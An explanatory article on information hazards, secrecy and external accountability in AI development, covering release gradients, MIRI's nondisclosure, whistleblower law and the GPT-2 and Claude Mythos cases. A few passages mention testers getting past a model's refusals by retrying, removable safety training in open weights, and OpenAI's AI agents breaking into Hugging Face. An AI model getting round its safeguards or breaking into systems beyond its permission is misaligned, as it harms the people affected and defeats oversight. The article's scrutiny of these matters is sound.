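# Secrecy in AI safety and external accountability

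## Information hazards, secrecy and external accountability

Some AI companies and AI safety researchers keep research findings, trained models or safety test results secret because they think publishing them could help someone cause harm. This secrecy protects the public if the fear is well founded, but it also prevents outsiders from checking what a developer has built or whether its statements about safety are true. The conflict is sharpest at frontier AI companies, which develop the most capable AI models, because they decide when to release a model and hold most of the evidence on whether that decision was sound.

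### Information hazards

In *Information Hazards* (2011), the philosopher Nick Bostrom defined an information hazard as a risk that arises when true information spreads, or might spread, and causes harm or enables someone to cause it. One type is the enemy hazard, in which information strengthens someone who means to do damage, such as a burglar who knows where a family keeps its money and when it will be home. A competitiveness hazard can arise without ill will, as when a job applicant loses the post because a rival knew more.

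Bostrom also classified information hazards by how the information spreads. The genetic sequence of a lethal pathogen is a data hazard. The idea of a fission bomb was an idea hazard because a capable physicist could work out the rest. Demonstrating that something is possible can also lead others to copy it. Drawing attention to a dangerous possibility already in the open literature creates an attention hazard. These distinctions matter for AI because a company that announces a striking result still reveals the idea, even if it withholds the method.

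Whether information is hazardous depends on whose interests are at stake. Bostrom gives the example of a criminal on the run, for whom information about his location is a hazard because the police may learn it. Bostrom's typology also includes intellectual property hazards and embarrassment hazards, so a company that hides an unflattering test result is avoiding an information hazard as he uses the term. Calling the result an information hazard does not show that hiding it benefits anyone but the company. Bostrom did not claim that it does. He set out to catalogue the harms information can cause, without assessing how common they are or how they compare with its benefits.

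The idea caught on among rationalists, who gather around the web forum LessWrong and try to reason more accurately, and among effective altruists, who look for the best ways to do good. Convergence Analysis' *What are information hazards*, a post for both groups, recommended the concept to people working on existential risks and tried to clear up misconceptions about it. In everyday use, people shortened the term to "infohazard" and applied it to the dangerous information itself, whereas Bostrom had meant the risk from it. This small change makes the danger sound like a property of the information, when it depends on who learns it and what they can do with it.

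### What developers withhold, and why

AI developers withhold research findings, model weights and evidence about risk. Research findings are ideas and methods, such as a new training technique. Model weights are the learned numbers that make up a trained model, and whoever has them can run and alter it. Evidence about risk includes test results, incident records and the reasoning behind a decision to release. Irene Solaiman's *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023) divides an AI system along similar lines into the model itself, the components that help outsiders analyse its risks, and the components that help them replicate it.

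Model weights, research findings and test results differ in how much they would help a malicious person. Anyone with the weights and suitable hardware can use the model at once, but exploiting a research finding still takes engineers and computing power. Most test results provide neither a usable model nor a useful finding, although a detailed account of which questions drew dangerous answers from a model would be an exception. If harm to the public were the only consideration, companies would probably guard weights closely and publish most of their evidence about risk. Verasight's *Americans want better AI safety guardrails* (2026), a survey of 1,690 US adults, found 89% in favour of requiring companies to disclose safety-test results for their most powerful systems.

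Besides preventing misuse, a developer may want secrecy to protect trade secrets, national security or its own reputation. Lawmakers treat reputation differently from the rest. California's SB 53, a 2025 law on frontier models, requires developers to publish safety documents but lets them redact passages, according to the law firm ZwillGen, to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. Protecting a developer's reputation is not one of the permitted grounds. A 1982 US presidential order went further and forbade officials to classify information to hide inefficiency or prevent embarrassment. The engineer Arthur Kantrowitz quoted the order in *The Weapon of Openness* (1989) and read the prohibition as a short guide to what people actually use secrecy for.

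Rules like these are hard to enforce because an outsider often cannot tell which motive is behind the secrecy. All four motives lead to the same visible result, a missing document or a blacked-out paragraph, and testing the stated reason would require reading the withheld text. The motives also overlap. Solaiman gives competition, intellectual property and misuse together as reasons for withholding the components that allow replication, and a company that acts on all three is not lying when it mentions only misuse.

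Outsiders sometimes cannot tell whether a developer has any safety test results to withhold. In 2025 Google released its Gemini 2.5 Pro model weeks before it published information about safety testing. Transformer's *We need to know what's happening with AI* pointed out that it was unclear in the meantime whether Google had done any. OpenAI released GPT-4.1 with no system card, the document in which a developer reports a model's tests and risks. Either haste or bad results could explain both cases.

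The same uncertainty can hurt people whose motives are good. In the 1930s the physicist Leo Szilard, who feared a nuclear bomb years before anyone knew how to make one, patented the idea of a chain reaction and persuaded the British government to keep the patent secret. The historian Spencer Weart (1976) recounts in *Scientists with a secret* that Szilard's British colleagues suspected he was after money.

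### Four steps of accountability

External accountability exists when outsiders can get evidence about a developer, judge it independently, and publish their judgment, and when that judgment has consequences. Secrecy can block any of these four steps, and fixing one does not fix the others.

External accountability first requires access to evidence, and how much access is enough depends on the question. Someone who can only type prompts into a chatbot may discover that it gives dangerous advice, but not whether the company knew. The person who weighs the evidence must also not answer to the developer. At present, AI companies "do the homework and grade the homework", as the policy researcher Peter Wildeford told Transformer. Freedom to publish matters because the public learns nothing from an expert who has seen all the evidence but signed a confidentiality agreement. Finally, a regulator,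 court, customer or investor has to act differently because of the finding. Otherwise, the developer can wait until public attention fades.

External accountability does not require that everyone see everything at once. *The Pitfalls of "Security by Obscurity"* (Hall, Mundahl and Park, 2025) compares AI with computer security, and describes a procedure called coordinated vulnerability disclosure. A researcher who finds a flaw in software tells its maker privately, gives the maker time to repair it, and then publishes. The flaw stays secret for a while, but the maker cannot choose to keep it secret permanently.

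### Degrees of release

Developers also have more than two options for releasing an AI system. Solaiman, who works at Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models, described a gradient of six levels of release, based on releases between 2018 and 2022.

| Level | What outsiders get | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Fully closed | Only what the developer announces; sometimes not even the knowledge that the model exists | DeepMind's Gopher |
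| Gradual or staged | Larger versions over time, while the developer watches for misuse | OpenAI's GPT-2 |
| Hosted | Use of the model through a simple interface, on the developer's servers | Midjourney |
| Cloud or API (an interface for other software) | Queries from the user's own programs, sometimes with the option of further training | OpenAI's GPT-3 |
| Downloadable | The weights, though not every other component | Meta's OPT-175B |
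| Fully open | All components, including training data and code | BigScience's BLOOM |

Outsiders can do more auditing and research as they move down the table, but the developer loses control. That control drops sharply once a model can be downloaded. A developer can monitor users of a hosted model or an API and cut them off, but it cannot recall a download. Weights can also leak during a planned, gradual release. Stability AI began by hosting its image generator Stable Diffusion, and the weights leaked 12 days later. Structured access, in which outsiders use or study a model on the developer's conditions and never receive the weights, falls in the middle of the gradient.

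Solaiman notes that hosted and API access cover only the model. A company can therefore let millions of people use a model while withholding the evidence about its risks, which was roughly the situation with Gemini 2.5 Pro in its first weeks. A company could also publish thorough test results for a model that nobody outside the company is allowed to use. An argument for publishing test results doesn't by itself justify publishing the weights, and much of the general case for openness supports publishing only the results.

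### The case for openness

Kantrowitz made that case about military technology in peacetime. He started from the philosopher Karl Popper's account of science as trial and the elimination of error, and distinguished ordinary errors, which people can correct without embarrassing anyone important, from cherished errors, which powerful people want to keep for reasons of money, politics or prestige. In open science, critics attack cherished errors in journals and at meetings. In a secret project, critics have no outside audience to appeal to, so a cherished error survives if its defender has high enough rank.

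He thought the damage grows with time. Once some insiders discover that secrecy protects them from blame and helps them in rivalries with other agencies, their colleagues notice and copy them. This takes years, and he used that to explain the successes of wartime secrecy. The scientific organisations of the Second World War were new, and their recruits brought the habits of open science with them.

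Kantrowitz took his evidence from cryptography. Bobby Inman, a former director of the US National Security Agency (NSA), had objected that open research by a handful of mathematicians might show other countries that their codes were weak. Kantrowitz replied that the NSA must then believe a few people working in the open would find things that foreign secret agencies miss, and that the same could be true of American agencies. The reply is clever, but it is inferred from one official's fear, and the essay has few other cases. Private companies also fit the theory poorly, since many develop products in secret without obvious decay. Kantrowitz could answer that the market corrects them, but that helps less with AI safety, because customers punish a product that works badly for them and may never notice a risk that falls on someone else.

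Computer security has a longer record of dealing with secrecy. In 1883 the cryptographer Auguste Kerckhoffs argued that a military cipher should stay safe even after the enemy has captured the system, and Hall and colleagues describe a broad consensus among security researchers against "security by obscurity", the practice of relying on concealment for protection. They grant that hiding a design can slow an attacker down, but they object to concealment as the main defence because the flaw is still there for an attacker to find, and the designers have shut out the people who might have found it first. This argument applies well to a company's safety tests, where outside critics can catch mistakes, but less well to model weights. A software maker can patch a flaw after disclosure, but nobody can patch the copies of a model that strangers have already downloaded.

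More than 1,800 people signed Mozilla's *Joint Statement on AI Safety and Openness* in 2023, including Yann LeCun, then at Meta, and the security expert Bruce Schneier. They conceded that malicious people can abuse open models, but answered that this is equally true of proprietary ones and held that public access and scrutiny make technology safer. They called the idea that tight proprietary control is the only protection against large-scale harm "naive at best, dangerous at worst". This criticism addresses only an extreme position, because a defender of secrecy needs to claim only that some things should stay closed. The statement gives no examples, and its aims call for different kinds of openness. Public scrutiny requires evidence about risk, while the new companies that the signatories wanted to help would benefit most from access to model weights. Some signatories worked for Meta, Mistral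 and Hugging Face, which had business reasons to favour open release.

### The case for secrecy

Defenders of secrecy can grant that it breeds waste and poor judgment and still deny that the damage compounds. The NSA and the large defence contractors have done secret technical work for decades, and they were not obviously much worse at it in the 1980s than in the 1950s. The comparison is rough, since bigger budgets could have masked a decline, but it was Kantrowitz who claimed there was a trend, and he did not demonstrate it. The NSA also probably discovered differential cryptanalysis, a powerful method of attacking ciphers, years before academic researchers published it, which would be surprising if the institution were in decay. If the damage from secrecy stays constant, a developer can weigh it against the benefit and accept it for as long as the danger lasts, but if it keeps growing,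 it will eventually outweigh the benefit of any secret programme.

The favourite historical example on this side is the secrecy of the early nuclear physicists. MIRI's *New report* (2015), which summarises a case study by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (an AI safety organisation), concluded that Szilard's patent achieved nothing and that his other efforts at secrecy were more successful. The first of those efforts failed. According to Weart, Szilard and his friends tried in early 1939 to get physicists outside the dictatorships to withhold results on the neutrons that uranium releases when it splits. Frédéric Joliot's group in Paris published anyway, and its April paper prompted scientists in Britain and Germany to alert their governments.

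The second attempt at secrecy, in 1940, succeeded. Enrico Fermi and Herbert Anderson at Columbia University had found that carbon absorbs very few neutrons, so graphite could serve as a nuclear reactor's moderator, the material that slows neutrons to keep the reaction going. Fermi thought secrecy was absurd but withheld the measurement when a senior colleague asked him to. German physicists later measured a much higher absorption, gave up on graphite and turned to heavy water, which they never had enough of. Weart wrote that if Fermi had published, the course of the war "might conceivably have been changed".

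That now looks doubtful. *Myths of Nuclear Graphite in World War II, with Original Translations* (Park, Herzele and Koeth, 2024) recalculates the measurements in the German reports. The German graphite contained about seven parts per million of boron, a strong absorber of neutrons, and was less pure than any that Fermi considered. A German physicist, Wilhelm Hanle, identified the boron within months. The German army knew about the boron when it reviewed the programme in February 1942, but still rejected carbon because it thought a purer grade was practically impossible to make. The Americans had access to an unusually clean petroleum coke from Pennsylvania. Knowing Fermi's number might have led the Germans to look for better graphite sooner, but it would not have given them the raw material.

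A paper by Louis Turner of Princeton is a better example. In May 1940 he worked out that a reactor could turn ordinary uranium into a new element, later named plutonium, which he predicted would itself undergo fission. Weart calls this the prescription for the easiest route to a bomb, and Szilard persuaded Turner to delay publication. Within weeks two Berkeley physicists, who had not seen the connection with fission, published the first step of the same process. The protests that followed helped the physicist Gregory Breit set up a committee that screened American fission papers before publication, with no government involvement. It circulated the sensitive ones among a limited number of researchers, and Breit expected to publish them eventually under their original dates. Competent critics in that group could therefore still catch scientific errors, but people outside it could not question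 the project because they did not know what it had found.

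## Withholding research findings and restricting what employees may disclose

### Private by default at MIRI

Breit's committee of nuclear physicists decided paper by paper what to hold back. The AI safety organisation MIRI instead made withholding the default, announcing in its *2018 update* (2018) that most results would stay inside the institute unless someone explicitly decided to release them, usually because they expected a specific safety benefit.

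MIRI was looking for new theoretical foundations for AI that would let developers reliably aim a powerful system at a chosen goal. Its executive director, Nate Soares, thought such a theory might help only with aiming, much as interval arithmetic bounds the rounding errors in a calculation without speeding it up. But it might also help people build more capable systems, as probability theory did when it played a central role in the discovery of image classifiers, though it cannot classify an image by itself. Since nobody could tell in advance which kind of insight they had, he favoured long delays before releasing findings.

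His other reasons had more to do with productivity. MIRI's researchers had begun to shy away from ideas whose consequences they had not yet thought through, and reported thinking more freely at closed retreats. Writing up half-formed ideas took time, and Soares doubted that outsiders would gain much from them. These reasons would justify privacy even for harmless research, so outsiders could infer very little about whether a result was dangerous from MIRI's decision to keep it private.

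Soares expected substantial drawbacks, including harder recruitment, less criticism from outside scientists and more difficulty raising money. One reviewer who compared AI safety charities for donors found the policy awkward. Donors who fund secret work may be paying for failure or idleness, but refusing to fund it gives researchers a reason to reveal dangerous material for money. The reviewer suggested that large donors could read the secret work and vouch for it to smaller ones.

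Some of the secrecy also applied between colleagues. In *My experience at and around MIRI and CFAR*, someone who worked at MIRI from 2015 to 2017 writes that researchers were told not to ask one another about their projects, because an honest answer might reveal that a secret project existed. An executive was supposed to connect people whose work overlapped. The account is contested. Defenders considered such rules a normal part of keeping secrets, while critics replied that knowing who had a secret project would not help anyone build anything. If the account is accurate, MIRI gave up even the criticism from trusted people that Breit's scheme had preserved.

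In 2018 Soares wrote that nobody on the team expected the research to end soon. In MIRI's *2020 updates and strategy* (2020), he reported that it had "largely failed". He did not know whether to blame MIRI's execution, the difficulty of the problem or the underlying theory. This is weak evidence against secrecy, since ambitious research often fails even when it is public. MIRI's leaders also gave up their own favourite project after about three years, which counts slightly against Kantrowitz's expectation that secret projects would preserve their leaders' cherished errors. But outsiders could not examine the work to find out why it failed, and they may repeat the same mistakes.

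### How infohazard norms fail in practice

One alignment researcher entered the field believing that infohazard norms were important, but by 2023 opposed strong versions of them, mainly because people who keep ideas private lose feedback. Many clever ideas in machine learning fail when someone tries them, or work only in small models, so it is hard to tell from a description whether an idea is dangerous. A person who keeps the idea private never hears from the colleague who has already tried it. People who fear an idea also rarely want to build it, so they seldom run the experiment that could settle the question.

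They also tend to overrate its novelty. Searching the literature is tedious and seems pointless for an idea they don't intend to use. The researcher had repeatedly heard people describe an idea as extremely hazardous, and later learned that it had been in the public literature for years, with mixed results. Journals seldom publish failures, so an idea that looks new may be one that several doctoral students tried and couldn't get to work.

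Machine learning has advanced through a wide network of people, many of whom were unknown in 2012, when the image classifier AlexNet appeared. If the experts of that year had kept later advances to themselves, most of the people who made the next ones would never have entered the field. Strong secrecy norms are better suited to a science in which a few geniuses solve the problem. A trusted circle that vets hazardous ideas is therefore a poor substitute for publication, and it would probably receive more requests than it could handle.

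Secrecy norms slow everyone down inside an organisation because colleagues cannot talk a problem through, and some hesitate even to share papers that anyone can download. Safety research also needs cooperation, and withholding information from a fellow researcher signals distrust.

Secrecy also confers status, which makes these problems worse. Someone who claims to have a dangerous idea looks both brilliant and responsible, and nobody can expose an exaggeration without seeing the idea. Access to secrets becomes a mark of rank, and senior people usually decide what counts as a secret. A leader can then defend a decision by saying the reasons are too dangerous to share, stop employees from telling each other what they know, or use the secrecy norm against a whistleblower.

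This is one person's experience, and the sample is probably skewed, because people would have been more willing to explain ideas they no longer thought dangerous. The ideas the researcher eventually heard may therefore have been less dangerous than the ones that stayed secret. The argument about incentives still holds, because people risk little by exaggerating when nobody can check their claims.

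The same critic still wanted some findings kept private, such as a new technique that made training a hundred times faster, and proposed four conditions for withholding a finding. There should be strong evidence that it advances AI capabilities by more than a typical paper at NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference, and that it works on real systems at scale. Researchers in the field should not already know it, and it should have no particular value for safety.

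A good objection to withholding only findings that work at scale is that one component of an entirely new kind of AI might do nothing impressive until the other components exist. A researcher who waited for proof at scale before withholding anything could therefore end up publishing every part. And if capability researchers will soon find the idea anyway, keeping quiet until then does little harm.

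Organisations can avoid some of these harms by publishing their disclosure rules. Conjecture, an AI safety company, published its internal infohazard policy partly "to encourage accountability". Employees and outsiders can then object when a manager departs from the policy, although outsiders still can't check the withheld findings.

### Research that serves both safety and capability

The condition that a finding have no safety value is hard to apply because much safety research also makes AI more capable. Interpretability research, which studies models' internal computations, is the standard example. An auditor could use it to detect a model deceiving its users, and an engineer could use the same methods to find out why a model performs badly and redesign it.

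In 2022 researchers at Anthropic described induction heads, components of language models that find an earlier occurrence of the current word and copy what followed it. Later that year a team at Stanford University and its collaborators used a small test of the same ability to work out why a rival type of language model lagged behind, then designed a new architecture, H3, to fix the weakness. This shows that published research on how models work can help improve their design, but not that publishing it does much harm, since H3 did not displace the dominant design and the team might have found the problem some other way.

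Reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's judgments of its answers, had a much larger effect. As *On closed-door AI safety research* describes, researchers intended it as an alignment technique, but it also made chatbots commercially successful, and that success funded more capability research. People still disagree about whether it did more good than harm.

Advocates of publication argue that interpretability needs far more researchers than the companies employ, and that outside auditors can't use methods they don't know about. They add that engineers have improved models for years by trial and error, with little help from interpretability.

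If interpretability research has contributed little to model design so far, that is probably because it has not yet explained much. It will become more useful for designing models as it improves, so a long record of harmless papers is poor evidence that the first paper to explain well how a model reasons will also be harmless. Capability teams are also larger and get faster feedback, so they might exploit such a result before safety teams did. Nobody can take back a published paper, but a researcher who waits can share the result privately and still publish it the next year.

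MIRI conceded that its worry mattered less if human-level AI was close, because its theories would not have time to influence capability research. That reasoning does not apply to interpretability, which studies current models and could affect the next training run. This risk supports delaying an unusually powerful result, but withholding a routine paper would certainly reduce scrutiny in order to avoid a speculative danger.

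### Mixed motives at AI companies

Companies have a commercial reason for secrecy that a nonprofit like MIRI mostly lacks. In the GPT-4 technical report of March 2023, OpenAI withheld details of the model's size, hardware, training data and training method, citing both competition and safety as reasons. Ilya Sutskever, then its chief scientist, told The Verge that competition was the more salient reason at the time, though he expected that to change. Outsiders could not have learned from the report alone which reason mattered more. OpenAI did include a long account of the model's risks, so it did not withhold all its evidence about safety.

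The Financial Times reported in April 2025 that Google DeepMind had placed a six-month embargo on "strategic" papers about generative AI and required researchers to convince several staff members before publishing. According to the summary in *On closed-door AI safety research*, former researchers said the company had become wary of papers that might help competitors or make its Gemini models look bad, including on safety. If they are right, the rules protect DeepMind's reputation as well as its trade secrets by withholding the kind of evidence outsiders most need.

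*On closed-door AI safety research* also suggests that companies may withhold safety research. A company might want to be the only one ready for a stricter law, or to market itself as the only safe developer. It might also withhold a technique that works but costs too much, because publishing it would lead people to ask why the company wasn't using it. A competitor could then release a model that the technique would have made safer, and outside researchers would waste time repeating the work.

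Good evidence shows that companies leave some safety research unpublished. Calvin French-Owen, a former OpenAI employee, wrote in 2025 that most of the company's safety work was never published, and an Anthropic researcher said that Anthropic did not publish everything. The evidence that companies do this to gain an advantage is weak, consisting mostly of a few conflicting recollections, some of them anonymous. Steven Adler, also formerly at OpenAI, recalled resistance to publishing research that drew attention to existential risk, while Leo Gao, a researcher there, said that the company published most of its work on the subject.

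Safety research may also go unpublished for innocent reasons. Writing a paper takes time, and much safety engineering is too minor to justify one. Some secrecy is plainly sensible, as when researchers find a way around the safeguards of a model already in use. The post cites a 2025 study in which people in the self-driving car industry described safety knowledge as a competitive edge, but that shows only that competition can give companies in another industry a reason to withhold it. The post's author is confident that the unpublished research exists but much less confident about why it is unpublished.

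### A procedure for infohazard exceptions

Outsiders could judge these motives more easily if companies had to put their reasons on record. In July 2026, Keivan Navaie of Lancaster University proposed a procedure for this in *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research*. It would require a reason to withhold a result, whereas MIRI had required a reason to release one.

A committee would decide on each restriction. It would include at least the lead researcher, a safety reviewer with no connection to the study and an outside expert in the field. If the knowledge was proprietary, a company could use its internal safety team in place of the outside expert, but it would still need a named external reviewer if the researchers claimed their work reduced the risk of catastrophic or deceptive failures. For research used to justify deploying a model, the decision would go to a board with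 standing members and recorded minutes, like those that review the ethics of medical experiments.

The members would sign a form that records five things:

- who could misuse the material, how and on what scale
- how plausible the harm is and how bad it would be
- whether redaction, aggregation or controlled access would reduce the danger
- the level of disclosure they chose, from full publication to delayed release
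- a date or condition for reconsidering the decision

A missing answer would be a reason to refuse the restriction. A public log would then show the disclosure level, the review date, the kinds of material withheld and the names of the people who signed. Outsiders could challenge a restriction for being too broad or continuing past its review date, or a committee for not being independent enough. A challenge would trigger a second review by a new committee, and at least half of its members would be people who had taken no part in the first decision.

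People who signed would have something to lose by exaggerating a hazard, and the review date would stop a temporary restriction from becoming permanent by neglect. The form would also make it awkward to pass off a competitive motive as a safety motive, because someone would have to describe a plausible misuser and persuade the other members to sign.

The appeal looks weaker because a challenger may argue that the threat model does not support the restriction, but the log need not publish that model. Navaie also does not specify who appoints the committee, and the lead researcher helps judge their own request. A log entry could also point people towards a dangerous line of research, which Bostrom called an attention hazard. Navaie tried out a related scoring system on eight alignment papers, but the committee is still a proposal.

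### The right to warn and whistleblower law

A review committee can't act on a problem that a company never tells it about, so the public may depend on an employee who is willing to speak. In 2024 Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher leaving OpenAI, risked nearly $2 million in vested equity by refusing to sign a lifelong promise not to disparage the company (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try*, 2026). OpenAI backed down after press coverage.

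That June, Kokotajlo and 12 other current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind signed an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. They asked AI companies not to enforce agreements that forbid criticism over risks, and to create an anonymous way for employees to reach the board, regulators and a qualified independent organisation. They also asked companies to let employees discuss risks openly, as long as they protected trade secrets.

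Their most contentious request was that companies not retaliate against employees who publicly disclose confidential information about risks after other channels have failed. An employee would have to judge whether the other channels had failed and whether the information was safe to release, which is the kind of individual judgment that infohazard policies try to prevent. But if employees can never go outside the official channels, a company can simply ignore their warnings.

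Ordinary US whistleblower laws protect people who report illegal conduct, but many of the risks that worried the signatories were not illegal. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, goes further by forbidding frontier developers to retaliate against certain employees who report a catastrophic danger to the state attorney general, federal authorities or people inside the company with the power to investigate. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal reporting channel.

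The whistleblower protection in California's AI law covers only employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents, and it does not cover disclosures to journalists. Winshell reported in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (2025) that late amendments narrowed eligibility and weakened safeguards that critics had sought. Federal protection specifically for AI whistleblowers was still a proposal in August 2026.

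Even under a broader law, it would still be hard to prove why a company dismissed someone. Sayidali and colleagues describe a senior safety executive whom OpenAI fired in January 2026, within weeks of her objecting to a product launch. The company said that she had discriminated against a male employee, which she denies, and that her dismissal was unrelated to her objections.

### The dismissals at OpenAI

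On 1 October 2026, the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had dismissed three members of its safety staff, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. Korbak had been the technical contact for METR, the nonprofit evaluator OpenAI had brought in to investigate a break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI's AI agents. OpenAI said the three had mishandled sensitive information outside company procedures.

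They replied in a four-page letter on 8 October that such abrupt dismissals were "chilling the open culture OpenAI has prized in the past", and that current employees were afraid to speak up. They denied any wrongdoing in their dealings with METR, and denied leaking to the news site The Information that there were concerns about OpenAI's ability to monitor its Astra model. They feared that OpenAI would use the dismissals to justify ending its work with METR or giving outside auditors less access.

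*Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (Forlini, 2026) reports that the three gave different accounts of what OpenAI had told them about their firing. Korbak said the company told him, verbally, not in writing, that the reason was how he had communicated with METR, though talking to METR was his job. Wang said the stated reason was that she had accessed an executive's email. She said OpenAI had given her that access for recruiting and that its IT staff never acted on her request to remove it. Balesni had worked with other companies on commitments to keep AI systems open to monitoring, and the letter states that he removed sensitive details before sharing material. He believed OpenAI had fired them for putting safety ahead of its near-term corporate interests.

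OpenAI rejected this in a statement on 9 October, saying that an investigation had found violations of "clear policies on handling sensitive information" and that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out" (Chan, *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*, 2026). The company told Forlini that it had found a pattern of misconduct, but did not disclose the specific reasons or link the dismissals to METR.

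OpenAI's account could be true. A company that holds dangerous information has to enforce rules about it, and even the Right to Warn signatories accepted that employees should protect trade secrets. Employers may also have legal reasons to say little about a dismissal. But nearly all the public detail comes from the three people who lost their jobs, and outsiders can't check their conduct or the policies OpenAI says they broke.

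The chilling effect exists whoever is right, because employees who work with outside evaluators have heard that a colleague lost his job over how he did the same work, and they don't know what he did wrong. OpenAI could reduce that fear without discussing the three cases by publishing its rules on what staff may tell outside evaluators.

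## Withholding model weights and unreleased models

### What outsiders can do with the weights

Outsiders who have a model's weights can check many of a developer's claims without waiting for an employee to speak up. People who use the model through a company's service can usually only send it questions and read its answers. Those with the weights can also record the model's internal calculations, which interpretability research requires, and retrain it to see whether a dangerous ability returns after the developer has taught it to refuse. They can repeat a test a year later on exactly the same model, whereas a company can change or retire a hosted model at any time.

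EleutherAI made the best-known case for releasing weights. Independent researchers founded the group in 2020 because they thought OpenAI was stifling research by not releasing GPT-3, as EleutherAI member Stella Biderman wrote for the US Senate. In *Why release a large language model*, EleutherAI argued that safety researchers without large budgets needed large models to study, since some abilities appear only at scale. It considered a model similar to GPT-3 fairly safe to study because people had already used GPT-3 without catastrophe. But EleutherAI would not have released a model with a quadrillion parameters (individual weights), over 5,000 times as many as GPT-3, because nobody could know what it might do.

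The group also thought that withholding achieved little. It guessed that OpenAI had done more than 99% of the damage by publishing the GPT-3 paper, which showed how simple such a model was to build. It also guessed that the most dangerous 1% of bad actors would cause nearly all the harm, and thought that well-funded actors could train their own models. The argument is strong for harms that take money and organisation anyway, such as a state propaganda campaign, but much weaker if a model lets an unskilled person do what previously took a well-funded team.

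### What the developer gives up

The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) points out in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* that a developer that releases a model's weights permanently loses the ability to monitor and ban users, filter dangerous requests, and strengthen its safeguards as people find ways round them. The developer can still train the model to refuse harmful requests, but people who have the weights can often undo that training easily. AISI's testers didn't need to undo it, because when the Chinese model DeepSeek V4-Pro occasionally refused a hacking task, they could just try again a few times.

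The nonprofit SaferAI found that GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, refused none of the offensive hacking or risky biology tasks in its tests, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*. The result partly reflects Z.ai's choices, since a more careful developer could have trained the model to refuse. But such training would mainly have stopped people unwilling to spend time removing it.

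### GPT-2

In February 2019, OpenAI's *Better language models and their implications* introduced GPT-2, a model that could write several fairly coherent paragraphs, and announced that the company would not release the full version. OpenAI worried that people would use it to generate fake news, impersonate others by email and automate abusive posts. It released a small version immediately and the larger ones over the next nine months. *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues, 2019) defended this schedule as giving OpenAI time to study each size before releasing the next.

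| Month in 2019 | Parameters | What OpenAI released with the model |
|---|---|---|
| February | 124 million | A paper and code for generating text |
| May | 355 million | Sample text from all four sizes, to help people build detectors |
| August | 774 million | A report on misuse and a template contract for sharing models with researchers |
| November | 1.5 billion | A detector for GPT-2's text |

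Other people could build the model too. By August, OpenAI had spoken with more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2, according to its *GPT-2 6-month follow-up*. Gokaslan and Cohen, two master's students at Brown University with no experience of language modelling, trained their own 1.5-billion-parameter version using about $50,000 worth of cloud computing. They published the weights before OpenAI published its own. *OpenGPT-2*, which they wrote with colleagues, reported similar scores to the original on most tests. Connor Leahy, a student in Munich who later co-founded EleutherAI, also planned to release a replication but changed his mind after talking to OpenAI and other researchers.

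OpenAI monitored public forums for misuse. It found some discussion and a few explicit plans, but nobody who seemed able to carry them out. Solaiman and colleagues attributed the discussion, which had died down by mid-May, to press coverage of the original announcement. If they were right, OpenAI's warning gave people the idea of misusing the model, an example of what Bostrom called an attention hazard.

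Partners who tested the model for OpenAI found more cause for concern. Researchers at the Middlebury Institute retrained GPT-2 to write propaganda for four extremist ideologies. Researchers at Cornell University asked people to rate the credibility of GPT-2's text out of 10. The largest model scored 6.91, against 6.72 for the version OpenAI had already released, and this small difference made OpenAI more willing to release the largest one. In November, OpenAI's *GPT-2 1.5B release* reported "no strong evidence of misuse so far", but the company admitted it could not be aware of every threat. Skilled groups such as state agencies don't usually discuss their plans on public forums.

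Many machine learning researchers thought OpenAI was seeking publicity and making its results harder to verify, while people working on AI policy mostly welcomed the experiment, according to CSET's *GPT-2 kickstarted the conversation about publication norms in the AI research community*. VentureBeat's *AI Weekly* reported that François Chollet, who created the programming library Keras, was among those who called it a publicity stunt. OpenAI had also given a few journalists the full model before it released the research, which the digital rights group EFF complained about. Giving journalists early access is hard to reconcile with a policy of caution, though they were unlikely to use the model for a disinformation campaign.

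The delay probably prevented little harm, since little seems to have followed the full release. OpenAI could not have known this in February, and studying the smaller models first was a reasonable way to find out. The delay also did limited damage to outside scrutiny because it ended after nine months.

### Claude Mythos Preview

Anthropic faced a more serious version of the problem in April 2026 with Claude Mythos Preview, a model that was unusually good at finding software flaws and working out how to exploit them. OpenAI had withheld GPT-2's weights. Anthropic already keeps the weights of its Claude models private, and in this case it also withheld general access to the hosted model. Its stated reason, in *Project Glasswing* (2026), was that no company had safeguards strong enough to prevent serious misuse. It gave access to about 50 organisations so that they could repair important software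 before attackers had similar tools. The launch partners included Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation, according to The Decoder's *From GPT-2 to Claude Mythos*.

Anthropic announced that the model had found thousands of serious flaws. Heidy Khlaaf, the AI Now Institute's chief AI scientist, who used to work on safety at OpenAI, objected that the company gave no false-positive rate and no comparison with existing automated tools. Without that rate, the count means little, because a bad tool can also report thousands of flaws. In comments that appear in the AI Now Institute's *Safety first puts Anthropic ahead in game of AI spin*, Khlaaf added that refusing even a limited release for independent evaluation helped Anthropic's "safety first" image and stopped experts from validating its claims.

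Anthropic answered part of this in May. Reviewers, mostly from independent security firms, had checked 1,752 of the open-source software flaws that the model rated as serious. They confirmed 90.6% as real and 62.4% as serious. AISI had also tested the model, which was the first to complete both of the institute's simulated cyberattacks. Anthropic still offered no systematic comparison with conventional security tools.

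The security expert Bruce Schneier, in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, objected that Anthropic was asking people to trust it without releasing details. He also denied that Mythos was better than other models at finding flaws, which is hard to reconcile with AISI's results. About five months into the project, Patrick Garrity, in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, found that Anthropic's dashboard reported 421 repaired flaws while its public ledger listed only 202. Among flaws with both ratings in the ledger, Claude had rated 91.5% as serious, while the software's maintainers had rated 51.3% as serious. Garrity works for a company that sells information about software flaws, and the mismatch may only reflect poor record-keeping. He was able to find it because Anthropic had published the ledger.

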